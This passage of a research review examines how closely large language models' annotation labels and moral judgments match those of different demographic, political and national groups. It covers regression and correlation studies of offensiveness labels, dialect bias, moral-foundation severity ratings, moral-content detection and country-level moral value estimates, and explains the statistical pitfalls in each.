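They also ran a logistic regression on exact matches with individual annotators. It had a pseudo-R² of 0.015 with only gender, ethnicity and dataset as predictors. Pseudo-R² measures how much better a regression predicts than one with no predictors, and 0 means no better. Even this small figure overstates the role of demographics, because it includes differences between datasets.

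Alipour and colleagues then added several possible confounders. A confounder is another factor that differs between groups and affects the match, so its effect can be mistaken for an effect of race or gender.

The first is difficulty, because a model would match a group less often if that group happened to receive harder texts, even without any skew. Alipour's team measure difficulty by how evenly a text's labels are spread over all the possible answers, which is label entropy on a different scale. Harder texts had far fewer matches.

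An annotator's sensitivity is their rank, from least to most offended, among the people who labelled the same text. Models tend to label text as offensive, so their labels match those of sensitive annotators more often. If a few very sensitive people in a group labelled many of the texts, the model may seem to favour the whole group.

Within-group agreement is how close an annotator's label is to the average for their own gender or ethnicity. A model can't match a group well if its members disagree with one another. The regression also controls for the label the annotator gave, because a model that often answers "offensive" will match anyone who does the same.

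With these controls added, pseudo-R² rose to 0.213 and the gap for Black annotators widened, its coefficient going from −0.071 to −0.118. If a model matched 60% of White annotators' labels, it would match about 58% of Black annotators' labels before the controls and 57% after them.

The two pooled studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find gaps of a few percentage points in exact matches. Brown's team consider gaps of this size negligible, while Alipour's team think a gap that recurs in every dataset is a reason for caution.

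### Whether the controls remove part of the effect

Controlling for disagreement could be a mistake if the groups' different readings cause the disagreement. Suppose White and Black annotators agree on 80 of 100 posts. On the other 20, every Black annotator says "offensive", every White annotator says "not offensive", and the model's label always matches the White annotators' label. The racial difference then causes the high entropy of those 20 posts.

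Yet controlling for entropy would not hide the gap in this example. Entropy is a property of the post, so it is the same for the Black and White annotators who read it. The control matters mainly when the groups read different posts. Brown and colleagues repeated their regressions without entropy and the results hardly changed, which fits this explanation.

A more serious problem is that both studies report an average over all posts. In the example, the model matches White annotators on 100% of posts and Black annotators on 80%, so the gap is 20 points overall but 100 points on the disputed posts. Similarly, an average gap of three points could be a gap of 15 points on the fifth of posts where the groups differ. Neither regression tests this, because neither lets the effect of race vary with entropy.

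Sensitivity is different because it is a trait of the annotator. If Black annotators rate a comment higher because they recognize an insult that others miss, their sensitivity is part of how race affects the label. Controlling for it means comparing Black annotators only with equally sensitive White annotators, which could remove some of the effect the study was meant to measure.

In Alipour's data, however, the gap grew after the controls. One plausible reason is that Black annotators and models both tend to label posts "offensive", so their labels often match even if they object to different posts. Controlling for the label removes the agreement that comes from this shared tendency.

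The rise from 0.071 to 0.118 could also be partly an artefact of the agreement measure. When only one Black annotator reads a post, that person's label is the group's average, so agreement is perfect by definition. This happens much more often in small groups. The regression then predicts more matches for those annotators than they have, and the coefficient for their ethnicity may grow to offset the difference. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the true gap is larger than it first seemed.

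### How small groups produce false gaps

A group's average is also noisier when fewer people contribute to it, and noise lowers correlations. Suppose that a model has no skew, and that its labels would correlate at 0.75 with the average of a very large number of annotators from either group. Suppose also that the ratings of two random members of the same group correlate at 0.4. This is the reliability of a single rater. For an average of k raters, the reliability is:

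reliability = 0.4k / (1 + 0.4(k − 1))

The observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability. With one rater per text, the reliability is 0.4 and the observed correlation is 0.75 × √0.4, or about 0.47. With five raters, the reliability is 0.77 and the observed correlation is about 0.66. The model seems to favour the larger group by 0.19, although it treats both groups identically.

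The table compares the White and Black figures for GPT-4o mini in the datasets that Alipour and colleagues used. The numbers of labels per text are estimates based on each dataset's size and each group's share of it.

| Dataset | White labels per text | Black labels per text | Correlation with White annotators | Correlation with Black annotators | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLPositionality | 9.2 | 1.1 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
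| POPQUORN | 6.4 | 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Annotators with Attitudes | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

(A figure below one means that many texts have no Black annotator at all. Those texts drop out of the comparison, and most of the rest have just one.)

The gap is by far the largest in the two datasets where the White averages come from the most people, which is what noise would produce.

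The annotators' overall agreement score in POPQUORN, 0.29, can stand in for the reliability of a single rater, which allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap is noise. If Black annotators were spread over the comments at random, and GPT-4o mini matched their views as well as it matched White annotators' views, the observed correlation for Black annotators would be about 0.47, or about 0.51 with a reliability of 0.4. The actual correlation was 0.42, so noise explains between two thirds and four fifths of the gap. For Asian annotators, the same calculation predicts a correlation between 0.45 and 0.49. The actual figure was 0.48, which leaves no gap for skew to explain.

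Sun and colleagues' finding that models are closer to White annotators has the same weakness, because they measured the distance from each group's average, and that distance also grows when the average is noisy. An inference Pei and Jurgens drew about human labels has this weakness too. The comments in POPQUORN already had offensiveness scores from an earlier project, and those scores correlated at 0.66 with the White average but only at about 0.4 with the Black and Asian averages. Pei and Jurgens took this as a sign that most of the earlier annotators were White. That may be true, but the correlations would differ considerably even if it were not.

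Noise is probably not the whole explanation, though. Hispanic annotators are about as scarce as Black annotators in three of the datasets, so their averages should be about as noisy. But GPT-4o mini correlated at 0.61 with Hispanic and 0.45 with Black annotators in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, and at 0.59 and 0.41 in NLPositionality. In Measuring Hate Speech the two correlations were nearly equal. The Social Bias Inference Corpus result is weak evidence, because the corpus has only 280 annotators and perhaps a dozen of them were Black.

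Alipour's regression is the better evidence because it compares the model with one annotator at a time instead of averaging a group's ratings. It estimates the gap at two or three percentage points, much smaller than the correlations suggest. This seems to be the best available estimate for models of that generation on English text.

### Equal panels, religion and region

Recruiting equal numbers from each group avoids the noise problem. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) did this for 6,822 synthetic posts about eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. Many of the posts came with an invented conversation around them. For each post, three members of the group it mentioned and three outsiders rated how toxic the post would be to that group.

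The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members did not, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. In posts about Asians, members more often saw harm where outsiders did not. If a model labels too much text as toxic, its labels may therefore be closer to those of well-meaning outsiders than to those of the people it is supposed to protect.

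Suvarna and colleagues scored ten existing systems against the members' labels. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with an average accuracy of 69.7%. GPT-4o was right on 75.0% of the posts about Muslims and 64.3% of those about Jewish people. The share of toxic posts also differed between the two groups, so the gap between these scores doesn't directly measure religious skew. Only about a third of the posts about Jewish people were toxic, so a program that always answered "not toxic" would score about 67% on them, compared with about 55% on the posts about Muslims. GPT-4o clearly beat such a program on the posts about Muslims but did no better than it on those about Jewish people. With only about 80 test posts per group, each group's accuracy figure has a margin of error of around ten points.

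These scores don't show whose labels the models match better, because Suvarna's team did not report accuracy against the outsiders' labels. They also trained a small Llama model on different sets of labels and tested it against the members' labels. It scored 75.2% when trained on members' labels, 72.3% on outsiders' labels and 74.9% on the majority label of both panels. The difference between the first and last figures is two of the 669 test posts.

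NLPositionality also has some evidence on religion. GPT-4's labels for the acceptability of everyday actions correlated at 0.73 with those of Christian volunteers and 0.72 with those of Muslim volunteers. Christians supplied six times as many labels, so the Muslim average was noisier and GPT-4's true match with Muslims may have been closer. The correlations were lower for Jewish (0.60) and Hindu (0.58) volunteers, but these groups supplied even fewer labels.

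In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) report a skew by age, gender and region together. They profiled four small models by the cases where a model chose a label that no human had chosen, then looked for the most similar people in the 21-country offensiveness dataset. The closest group varied by model when the profiles came from that dataset, but when they came from three other datasets, every model was closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa.

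Lai's team attribute this to training text that all the models share. But the results were almost identical across all the models and all three datasets, which suggests that the method may be measuring differences among the human annotators and very little about the models. Each profile consists of only three numbers. The differences between groups are also modest. About 29% of the Oceanian women and 22% of the African men were among the quarter of annotators most similar to a model.

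### Politics and disability

Race and gender may not be the most useful categories for finding skew, because they predict people's labels poorly. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, found that gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together explained about 8% of the variation in whether people called a tweet sexist, much less than the tweet's content did.

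Annotators sometimes differ more by political views than by demographic group. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), 375 people labelled comments on news about LGBTQ+ people, and their labels differed more by party than by sexual orientation. Models trained on Republicans' labels scored lower than models trained on Democrats' or Independents' labels. This could mean that the models capture Republican views less well, or that the Republicans' labels were less consistent.

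*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, found that the further right annotators were politically, the more likely they were to label a post as hate speech. The correlation was weak, at about 0.14. A model that flags a lot of hate speech therefore does not necessarily match the judgments of left-leaning annotators.

The evidence on disability is mixed. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on text about autistic people. The models recognized the vocabulary but often missed what made a passage offensive because they relied on keywords. Human annotators also considered who was speaking and what effect the words might have.

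In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), disabled people judged annotations by GPT-4o and by trained members of the disability community. The judges agreed with both sets equally. They preferred GPT-4o's annotations for their clear and consistent style, but valued the emotional depth of the human ones. Agreeing with an explanation after reading it is easier than independently choosing the same label, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

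### Dialect

The clearest recent evidence of unequal treatment concerns the people who write texts rather than those who label them. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) traces the problem to human labels. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Human annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

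Newer models still rate text differently depending on its dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared ratings of text in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and in standard American English. All 19 models rated the AAVE texts as less professional in tone, by 0.77 points on average, and their writers as less educated, by 0.69 points. Eighteen also rated the AAVE texts as more toxic, but by only 0.09 points. This bias would therefore affect toxicity labels much less than labels for how professional or educated a writer sounds.

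This problem is different from matching one group's labels better than another's. Black annotators might also rate the dialect as less professional, so a model could agree equally well with Black and White annotators and still penalize Black writers. Comparing its labels with each group's would then not reveal the problem.

The same bias affects reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score answers. Their scores are then used to train other models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less often on text in African American Language than on text in White Mainstream English. The models often gave lower scores to the versions in African American Language, and they favoured replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American Language.

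## How models rate and detect different moral concerns

Country, race and gender each explain only a little of how a person labels a text, so a model could match every demographic group about equally well and still be skewed towards one moral outlook. For example, it might judge cruelty more harshly than most people do and disloyalty less harshly.

Some researchers ask models how wrong an act is, and others ask them which moral concerns a text expresses. Models look slanted on the first task but do better than most human annotators on the second.

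### Rating 116 moral violations

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 116 one-sentence scenarios to 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Most scenarios violate one of six moral foundations, with about 16 scenarios for each: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity (which Kirgis calls sanctity) and liberty, which was added to the theory later and covers coercion and domination. In a loyalty scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In an authority scenario, a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders. Other scenarios only break a social convention, as when someone uses an old rotary phone and refuses to replace it.

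The models rated each act from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"), as people had done in an earlier survey. Kirgis then calculated the mean difference between each developer's models and the human average:

mean difference = (1 / n) Σ (model rating − average human rating)

The sum covers the n ratings that a developer's models gave to the scenarios for one foundation. A result of −0.5 for loyalty would mean the models rated disloyal acts half a point less wrong than people did.

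On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less wrong. The gap was largest for loyalty. Kirgis shows the differences only in a chart, without giving numbers, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the slant than for its exact size.

The models ranked the moral foundations in roughly the same order as people did, but were even more lenient about disloyalty. When Americans first rated these scenarios, loyalty violations had the lowest average of any foundation, at 2.0, and purity violations had the highest, at 2.8.

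OpenAI's models rated loyalty violations especially low, while models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human average overall. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the human average than smaller or earlier ones. This trend is based on two to six models per developer, the newest from the first half of 2025.

Kirgis suggests that loyalty scenarios often set loyalty against honesty, which developers train models to value. A mayor who says the neighbouring town is much better may be disloyal, but he may also be telling the truth. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

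A high correlation between model and human ratings would not rule out such a slant. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 between human ratings of 68 sentences and the moral ratings given by three small open models. But correlation ignores any constant difference, so a model that rated every sentence one point lower than people did would still have a correlation of 1. A model that matched human ratings except for rating each loyalty violation half a point lower would still correlate with them at well over 0.9 on scenarios like Kirgis's.

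### Which humans the models differ from

The human baseline in Kirgis's study consists of 416 Americans aged 18 to 40 from an online panel, chosen to include equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Their ratings are more than a decade old. Kirgis describes this sample as nationally representative of the United States, which overstates how well it represents the country. The study shows that models differ from a politically balanced group of younger Americans, but it does not establish that they differ from Americans in general.

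Comparing models with a Western baseline can't show that they have a "Western" slant. Hopp, Jargow and colleagues (2024), in *The Dutch moral foundations stimulus database*, translated 120 of the scenarios and had Dutch crowd workers rate them. The overall pattern was similar to the American one, with physical harm rated worst and disloyalty least bad.

Two of the loyalty scenarios were exceptions. In one, a Dutch swimmer cheers as a Chinese rival beats his teammate to the gold medal. In the other, a former Secretary of State publicly gives up his Dutch citizenship. Just over half of the Dutch raters said that neither act was wrong. The American set includes only scenarios that at least 60% of raters had assigned to the intended foundation, so most Americans must have considered the original versions disloyal. A model that saw nothing wrong with the swimmer would disagree with most of the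 Americans and agree with most of the Dutch. (Each scenario had only about 22 Dutch raters, so these majorities are uncertain.)

Kirgis calls the models' slant liberal because American liberals tend to put more weight on care and fairness, and conservatives put more weight than liberals do on loyalty, authority and purity. That pattern comes mainly from questionnaires about abstract principles. Hopp and colleagues point out that when Americans judged these scenarios, their fairness ratings were unrelated to their politics. In the Dutch sample, right-leaning people rated unfairness as slightly worse (correlation of 0.18). The fairness scenarios mostly concern cheating and free riding, which conservatives also dislike. The models' leniency about disloyalty and disobedience is therefore better evidence of a liberal slant than their severity about unfairness.

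### Average rankings and single judgments

A model can show a slant on average without applying the same priorities every time. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices fitted any consistent ranking. They showed five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, pairs of scenarios from the same collection and asked which violation was worse. If a model's ranking is consistent and it considers disloyalty worse than disobedience, and disobedience worse than unfairness, it should also consider disloyalty worse than unfairness.

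Each model judged 12 sets of paired scenarios, one for each of six severity levels in each of two presentation orders. The choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets across all models. But changing which scenario came first changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. For xAI's Grok, one such change moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged the results across all the sets, the rankings became consistent for four of the five models. Physical harm ranked worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people had ranked them in an earlier study. Purity came second or third for all four, so their rankings did give it weight. Yet the averaged rankings did not match any ranking from the individual sets.

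This makes the low weight on loyalty more credible as an average but less useful for predicting a single label. Kirgis's models rated one scenario at a time, so the order of two options could not affect their ratings. Wasson's team also had the models answer without reasoning first, and reasoning might have made their choices more consistent.

Models seem able to recognize that loyalty influences people even when they give it little weight themselves. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked models about reporting wrongdoing by people at varying degrees of closeness. Loyalty played a larger part in their reasoning when they predicted what people would do than when they judged what was right. This difference may be accurate, since people sometimes protect a friend while believing they shouldn't.

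### Detecting moral concerns in 100,000 texts

Recognizing a moral concern is a separate task from deciding how much it matters. The largest test of recognition, *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025), compared Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick with 683 human annotators on about 106,000 texts. The texts came from three existing collections, one of tweets, one of news passages, and one of Reddit comments, which Trager's team built. For each text, the models answered true or false on whether it expressed care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity.

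Skorski and Landowska did not take a majority vote as the correct answer. They used a Bayesian method that estimates how often each annotator misses a foundation or sees one that isn't there, and at the same time how likely each text is to express it. For a given set of votes:

probability that a foundation is present ∝ how common it is × the chance of each annotator's vote if it is present

The method does the same calculation for "absent" and scales the two results to add up to 1. Suppose that 20% of texts appeal to loyalty, and that annotators mark half of the texts that do and 10% of those that don't. If one of three annotators marks a text, the figures are:

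- present: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025
- absent: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.065

The text then has a 28% chance of appealing to loyalty (0.025 / 0.090). With two votes out of three, the chance is 78%. A majority rule would record the text with one vote as a plain "no", and a rule that counts any single vote would record it as a "yes".

The method doesn't fix a label in advance, but it still assumes that every text has one true answer, so it treats variation in human labels as annotator error. The 28% measures uncertainty about which answer is true, not the share of readers who legitimately see an appeal to loyalty.

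By this standard the models did very well, ranking at or above the 75th percentile of human annotators in 38 of 45 comparisons (three models, three collections and five foundations). The exceptions include DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which both ranked at the 43rd percentile on fairness in Reddit comments. The Reddit collection had only six human annotators, so one annotator can move a model's rank by about 14 percentile points.

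The average error rates below come from Skorski and Landowska's figures for each model and collection. A miss is a text that expresses the foundation but doesn't get the label, and a false alarm is the reverse.

| Foundation | Misses, models | Misses, people | False alarms, models | False alarms, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 10% | 51% | 20% | 9% |
| Fairness | 22% | 46% | 18% | 11% |
| Loyalty | 18% | 53% | 19% | 10% |
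| Authority | 20% | 55% | 18% | 12% |
| Purity | 25% | 59% | 7% | 8% |

Overall, the models missed 19.4% of the moral content and people missed 52.7%, but the models had a higher false-alarm rate (16.1%, compared with 10.1% for people). False alarms matter more when a foundation is rare. If 100 of 1,000 posts appeal to loyalty, a typical human annotator would mark about 138 posts as loyalty appeals and a typical model about 226. The model would find many more of the real appeals, but a researcher who simply counted its labels would conclude that loyalty is more than twice as common as it is.

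False alarms also add up across foundations. A model with an independent 16% chance of a false alarm on each of five foundations would find moral content in 58% of texts that have none. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked at only the 14th percentile in judging whether a Reddit comment had any moral content.

### How far to trust the ranking

The method gives each model some influence over the answers used to score it. Skorski and Landowska added the model as one more annotator before estimating which foundations were present. In the loyalty example, a "yes" from a model with average error rates would raise the estimated chance that loyalty was present from 28% to 66%. The model's vote had a large effect on the news passages, which had only about 1.3 human labels each, and the three models also ranked highest there. This influence doesn't guarantee a good rank, since OpenAI's GPT-5 mini,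 which was tested only on the news passages, came out near the middle on three foundations.

The rule for deciding the correct answer can reverse the result. In an earlier study, the same two researchers counted a foundation as present if any one annotator had marked it, and found that models missed more than expected. The Bayesian method treats many of those lone votes as probable mistakes, and under it the models appear more sensitive than people.

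To check the new result, an independent expert reviewed posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had, and agreed with the models in most cases. But the expert was checking existing labels rather than choosing them from scratch. In one published example, a comment tells someone to call the police about a stolen cat. No human annotator marked any moral content in it, while Claude marked care, fairness and authority, the last because the comment appeals to the police. An equally plausible reading is that the writer only wants the cat returned and is not making a moral point.

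### Why good detection can coexist with a slant

The three models' detection errors don't follow the pattern in Kirgis's severity ratings. These models missed fairness slightly more often than loyalty or authority, although Kirgis's models rated unfairness more severely than people did and violations of loyalty and authority less severely. The three models missed care least often and purity most often, but people also missed purity most often.

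GPT-5 mini's results look more like those of Kirgis's models. On the news passages, it ranked at the 81st percentile for care and the 76th for fairness, but between the 45th and 49th for loyalty, authority and purity. These results come from one small model on one collection, so they are weak evidence of a general problem.

A model can correctly label "stand with our troops" as an appeal to loyalty and still rate disloyalty as a minor fault. High detection scores therefore do not show that a model's ratings of how wrong something is are neutral. Only DeepSeek-V3 was in both studies, and neither study tested whether a model that rates disloyalty leniently also fails to detect it.

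### English corpora and translated labels

All three collections are in English, and most of their texts come from English-speaking countries. When Skorski and Landowska's models agree with human annotators, they agree with people reading English posts and news, often about American politics. The results can't show whether the models would recognize an appeal to authority in a Polish or Korean post, or whether Polish or Korean readers would share these annotators' view of what counts as one.

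Few alternatives exist. *MFTCXplain* (2025) is a multilingual dataset with moral-foundation labels, but it covers only hate speech. Questionnaires are available in more languages, and Aksoy (2024) gave four models a questionnaire in eight languages to test whether norms rooted in English dominate their answers. But questionnaires measure which principles a model endorses, so they can't replace labelled texts.

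Translation is a cheap way to address the shortage. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used Claude to translate about 50,000 of the tweets and Reddit comments into Polish for roughly $200, then trained the same kind of simple classifier on the English and Polish versions, using the labels from the original English text for both.

The classifiers were scored by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random text that expresses a moral foundation above a random text that doesn't (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The Polish scores were 0.001 to 0.019 lower than the English ones, depending on the foundation and the collection. For care in Reddit comments, for example, the score was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish. The gaps tended to be larger for collections with a lot of African American English, where the translator had to paraphrase. Some translations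 also changed the tone. In one post, the neutral "sleeping with her" became a much coarser phrase in Polish, which might affect whether a reader sees a violation of purity.

Authority had the largest gap in both collections. Skórski attributes this to cultural differences in how Poles express authority, but the study cannot support that explanation. English-reading annotators labelled the original English posts, and no Polish annotators relabelled the translations, so a loss of meaning in translation explains the gap just as well.

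The study shows that most of the clues behind the English labels survive translation. A classifier trained this way would label Polish posts roughly as the original annotators labeled English ones. It would also reproduce any skew in their labels, and good AUROC scores would not reveal it.

### The morals of stories in 14 languages

To find out how readers differ across languages, Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, translated summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, into all 14 languages. For every story in every language, three people from the country matching that language wrote the story's moral in a sentence, giving 588 human morals. Seven models did the same task with persona prompts that told them to answer as a native speaker from that country.

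Wu and Piper used software to score how similar two morals are in meaning. Morals that two people wrote in the same language about the same story scored 0.43 on average. The score was 0.47 when one moral came from a person and the other from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these models were closer to a typical person than people were to each other. Readers also preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in a survey with more than 2,100 choices.

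The morals that models wrote for stories varied much less across languages than those people wrote. Morals by people writing in different languages scored about 0.42 for similarity, while GPT-4o's scored 0.68 and Gemini's 0.57. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals. For a Korean novel, human readers offered "Fate takes strange paths" and "Fate always finds you", while GPT-4o wrote about selfless love and sacrifice.

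This is clear evidence that the model's morals vary less than people's, but weaker evidence that cultural differences are being lost. Morals from people who shared a language were only about 0.01 more similar than morals from people who didn't, so most of the human variety came from individuals. The comparison is also between many people and one model, and even a well-travelled person who wrote all 14 morals for a story would probably repeat themselves. Still, replacing 42 readers per story with one model loses the same amount of variety whether that variety is cultural or individual.

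Wu and Piper also sorted the morals by the values they expressed, such as security, benevolence, power and pleasure. Compared with the human morals, the models' morals expressed common values like security and benevolence more often and rarer ones like power less often. When GPT-4o sorted the morals, it found none of the ten listed values in 35.9% of the human morals, but in only 2.6% of the models' morals. With Gemini, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. GPT-4o and Gemini had also written the models' morals, and they may be better at recognizing values in sentences like their own.

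## Estimating the moral values of 48 countries

To label a post the way a Nigerian or Indonesian reader would, a model has to capture something about what people in those countries value. Researchers can check this against international surveys, which record how strongly people endorse moral principles and which acts they consider justifiable. Models do fairly well on these checks overall, but usually do worse for countries outside the West.

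### Ten guesses per question

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compares models' estimates with the answers of 90,802 people in 48 countries. Participants had rated statements from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire covering the same six moral foundations as the Reddit corpus. The researchers asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would answer. They asked every question ten times and collected 103,680 answers, according to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026). They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

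The study's 103,680 answers make it sound more precise than it is, because asking a model the same question again mostly produces the same guess. The answers come in six sets of 17,280, each with ten answers to each of the questionnaire's 36 statements for each of 48 countries. Each set yields 288 estimates, one per foundation per country.

The human data came from an online survey, so the researchers reweighted it to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. Suppose 70% of a country's participants are under 30, but only 35% of its adults are. Each younger person's answer then counts half as much (0.35 / 0.70), and each older person's counts about 2.2 times as much (0.65 / 0.30). If the younger group averages 3.0 on purity and the older group 3.6, the country's score rises from 3.18 to 3.39.

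Reweighting can't correct for differences that the weights leave out, such as education. People who answer online surveys in Morocco may be better educated and less traditional than other Moroccans. If so, the country's true purity score is higher than the survey's, and a model that underestimates the survey's score underestimates the true score by even more.

To measure how far a model's picture of a country was from the survey's, Zewail's team used Euclidean distance, which combines the errors on all six foundations:

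distance = √ Σ (model's estimate − survey average)²

A model that is 0.2 points too high on every foundation has a distance of 0.49, and so does a model that is 0.49 points too low on purity and exactly right on everything else. The distance measures how large the errors are but not their direction, so finding the direction requires looking at the individual differences.

### Too high for the West and too low elsewhere

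The models overestimated overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The survey had about 1,900 participants per country on average, so small samples are unlikely to explain this pattern, though they may explain some of the racial gaps in offensiveness labels.

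According to Dolan, the models tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries. They underestimated equality and purity in most countries, especially less Westernized ones, so not all the errors followed the regional divide. Kirgis's severity ratings also leaned toward care and away from purity, but they leaned away from authority, so the country estimates don't simply repeat the models' own priorities.

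Zewail and colleagues interpret the regional pattern as a bias in favor of the West. They compare it to a stereotype in which people credit groups like their own with more good qualities than other groups. But a model that barely distinguished between countries could produce the same pattern. Suppose the true average is 3.4 in one Western country and 4.0 in one non-Western country, and a model estimates 3.5 for both. Its estimate is then 0.1 too high for the first and 0.5 too low for the second.

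That model shows both narrowing and skew, since its single guess is closer to the Western average. This fits a map in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), which shows that GPT-4o is more accurate for Western nations. The right fix depends on the explanation, because a model that rates Western countries too favorably needs a correction for those countries too, while a model that can't tell countries apart needs better information about non-Western ones.

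Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, told Dolan that models may be more accurate for countries with a freer press, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. These countries are also rich and Western, so they are weak evidence that press freedom itself improves accuracy. Atari suspects that the training text and the later tuning that makes chatbots polite and safe both contribute, but the cause is still unknown.

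The models are also old by now. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may know more about Morocco.

### Changing the language and the questionnaire

Zewail's team checked whether language caused the errors. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations.

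The questionnaire could also be at fault. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of psychological tests, reports that an older moral foundations questionnaire worked well in Western samples, but its five-part structure did not hold up in a study of 27 countries. If people in different countries understand the statements differently, the survey averages are a poor standard for judging a model. The newer six-part version did better in a study of 19 countries, still far fewer than 48.

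The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with a different theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, which treats morality as seven strategies for cooperating, including family values, reciprocity and bravery. The data covered 63 countries and 29 languages. The models' estimates again deviated most for non-Western populations, so the result is much less likely to depend on the wording or structure of one questionnaire.

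It doesn't rule out a problem that affects both questionnaires. In some countries, people may be more likely to agree with any statement, which would raise their scores on every moral value. A model that estimated their values correctly but ignored this habit would appear to underestimate them all. This most affects claims about a country's overall moral concern. Claims about its priorities, such as whether people rate purity above equality, are safer because the habit raises both scores.

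### How a correlation of 0.90 can hide a regional gap

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) reported a more positive main result using questions about particular acts. It used 19 topics in 55 countries from the World Values Survey, which asks how justifiable acts such as divorce, bribery and stealing are, and eight topics in 39 countries from a 2013 Pew Research Center survey. Each of 20 models had to recall a country's norms on a topic, reason about whether the act was acceptable there, and give a score from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable). The researchers averaged five answers per question.

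The best model, Claude 3 Opus, had a correlation of 0.90 with the World Values Survey. The average across all 20 models was about 0.77 for all countries, 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones. The strongest models showed the same geographic pattern, with the best results in Western Europe and North America and worse ones in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East.

An overall correlation can be high even if the model contains no information about individual countries, because people almost everywhere condemn stealing more than divorce. In the invented example below, a model gives the Western answers for both a Western and a non-Western country.

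| Act | Western survey average | Non-Western survey average | Model's answer for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Accepting a bribe | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Cheating on taxes | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Divorce | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Contraception | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Homosexuality | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.5 |

The model's correlation is 1.00 for the Western country, 0.71 for the other and 0.83 for all 12 answers together. Even 0.71 looks respectable, although the model's estimate for homosexuality is off by 1.3 points on a scale that spans two points. Adding more acts that both countries condemn would raise the overall correlation without improving the model.

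More generally, a model that always gives a topic's worldwide average has a correlation of:

r = √(share of the variation that comes from differences between topics)

If topics account for 70% of the variation in the survey, this model scores √0.7, or 0.84. A better test of how well a model captures differences between countries would check whether it ranks them correctly on each topic.

Correlations can also exaggerate a regional gap. Suppose a model's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every country. In a country where the scores for different acts have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.3²), or 0.86. In a country where people disapprove of nearly everything on the list, the standard deviation of the scores might be only 0.25, and the correlation would be 0.64. The difference of 0.22 is about the size of the gap in *EvalMORAAL*, even though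 the model is equally accurate in both countries.

The gap is probably not just an artefact of this kind. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) measured the average size of GPT-4o mini's errors and its correlations with survey answers. The errors were larger and the correlations lower outside English-speaking and Western European countries.

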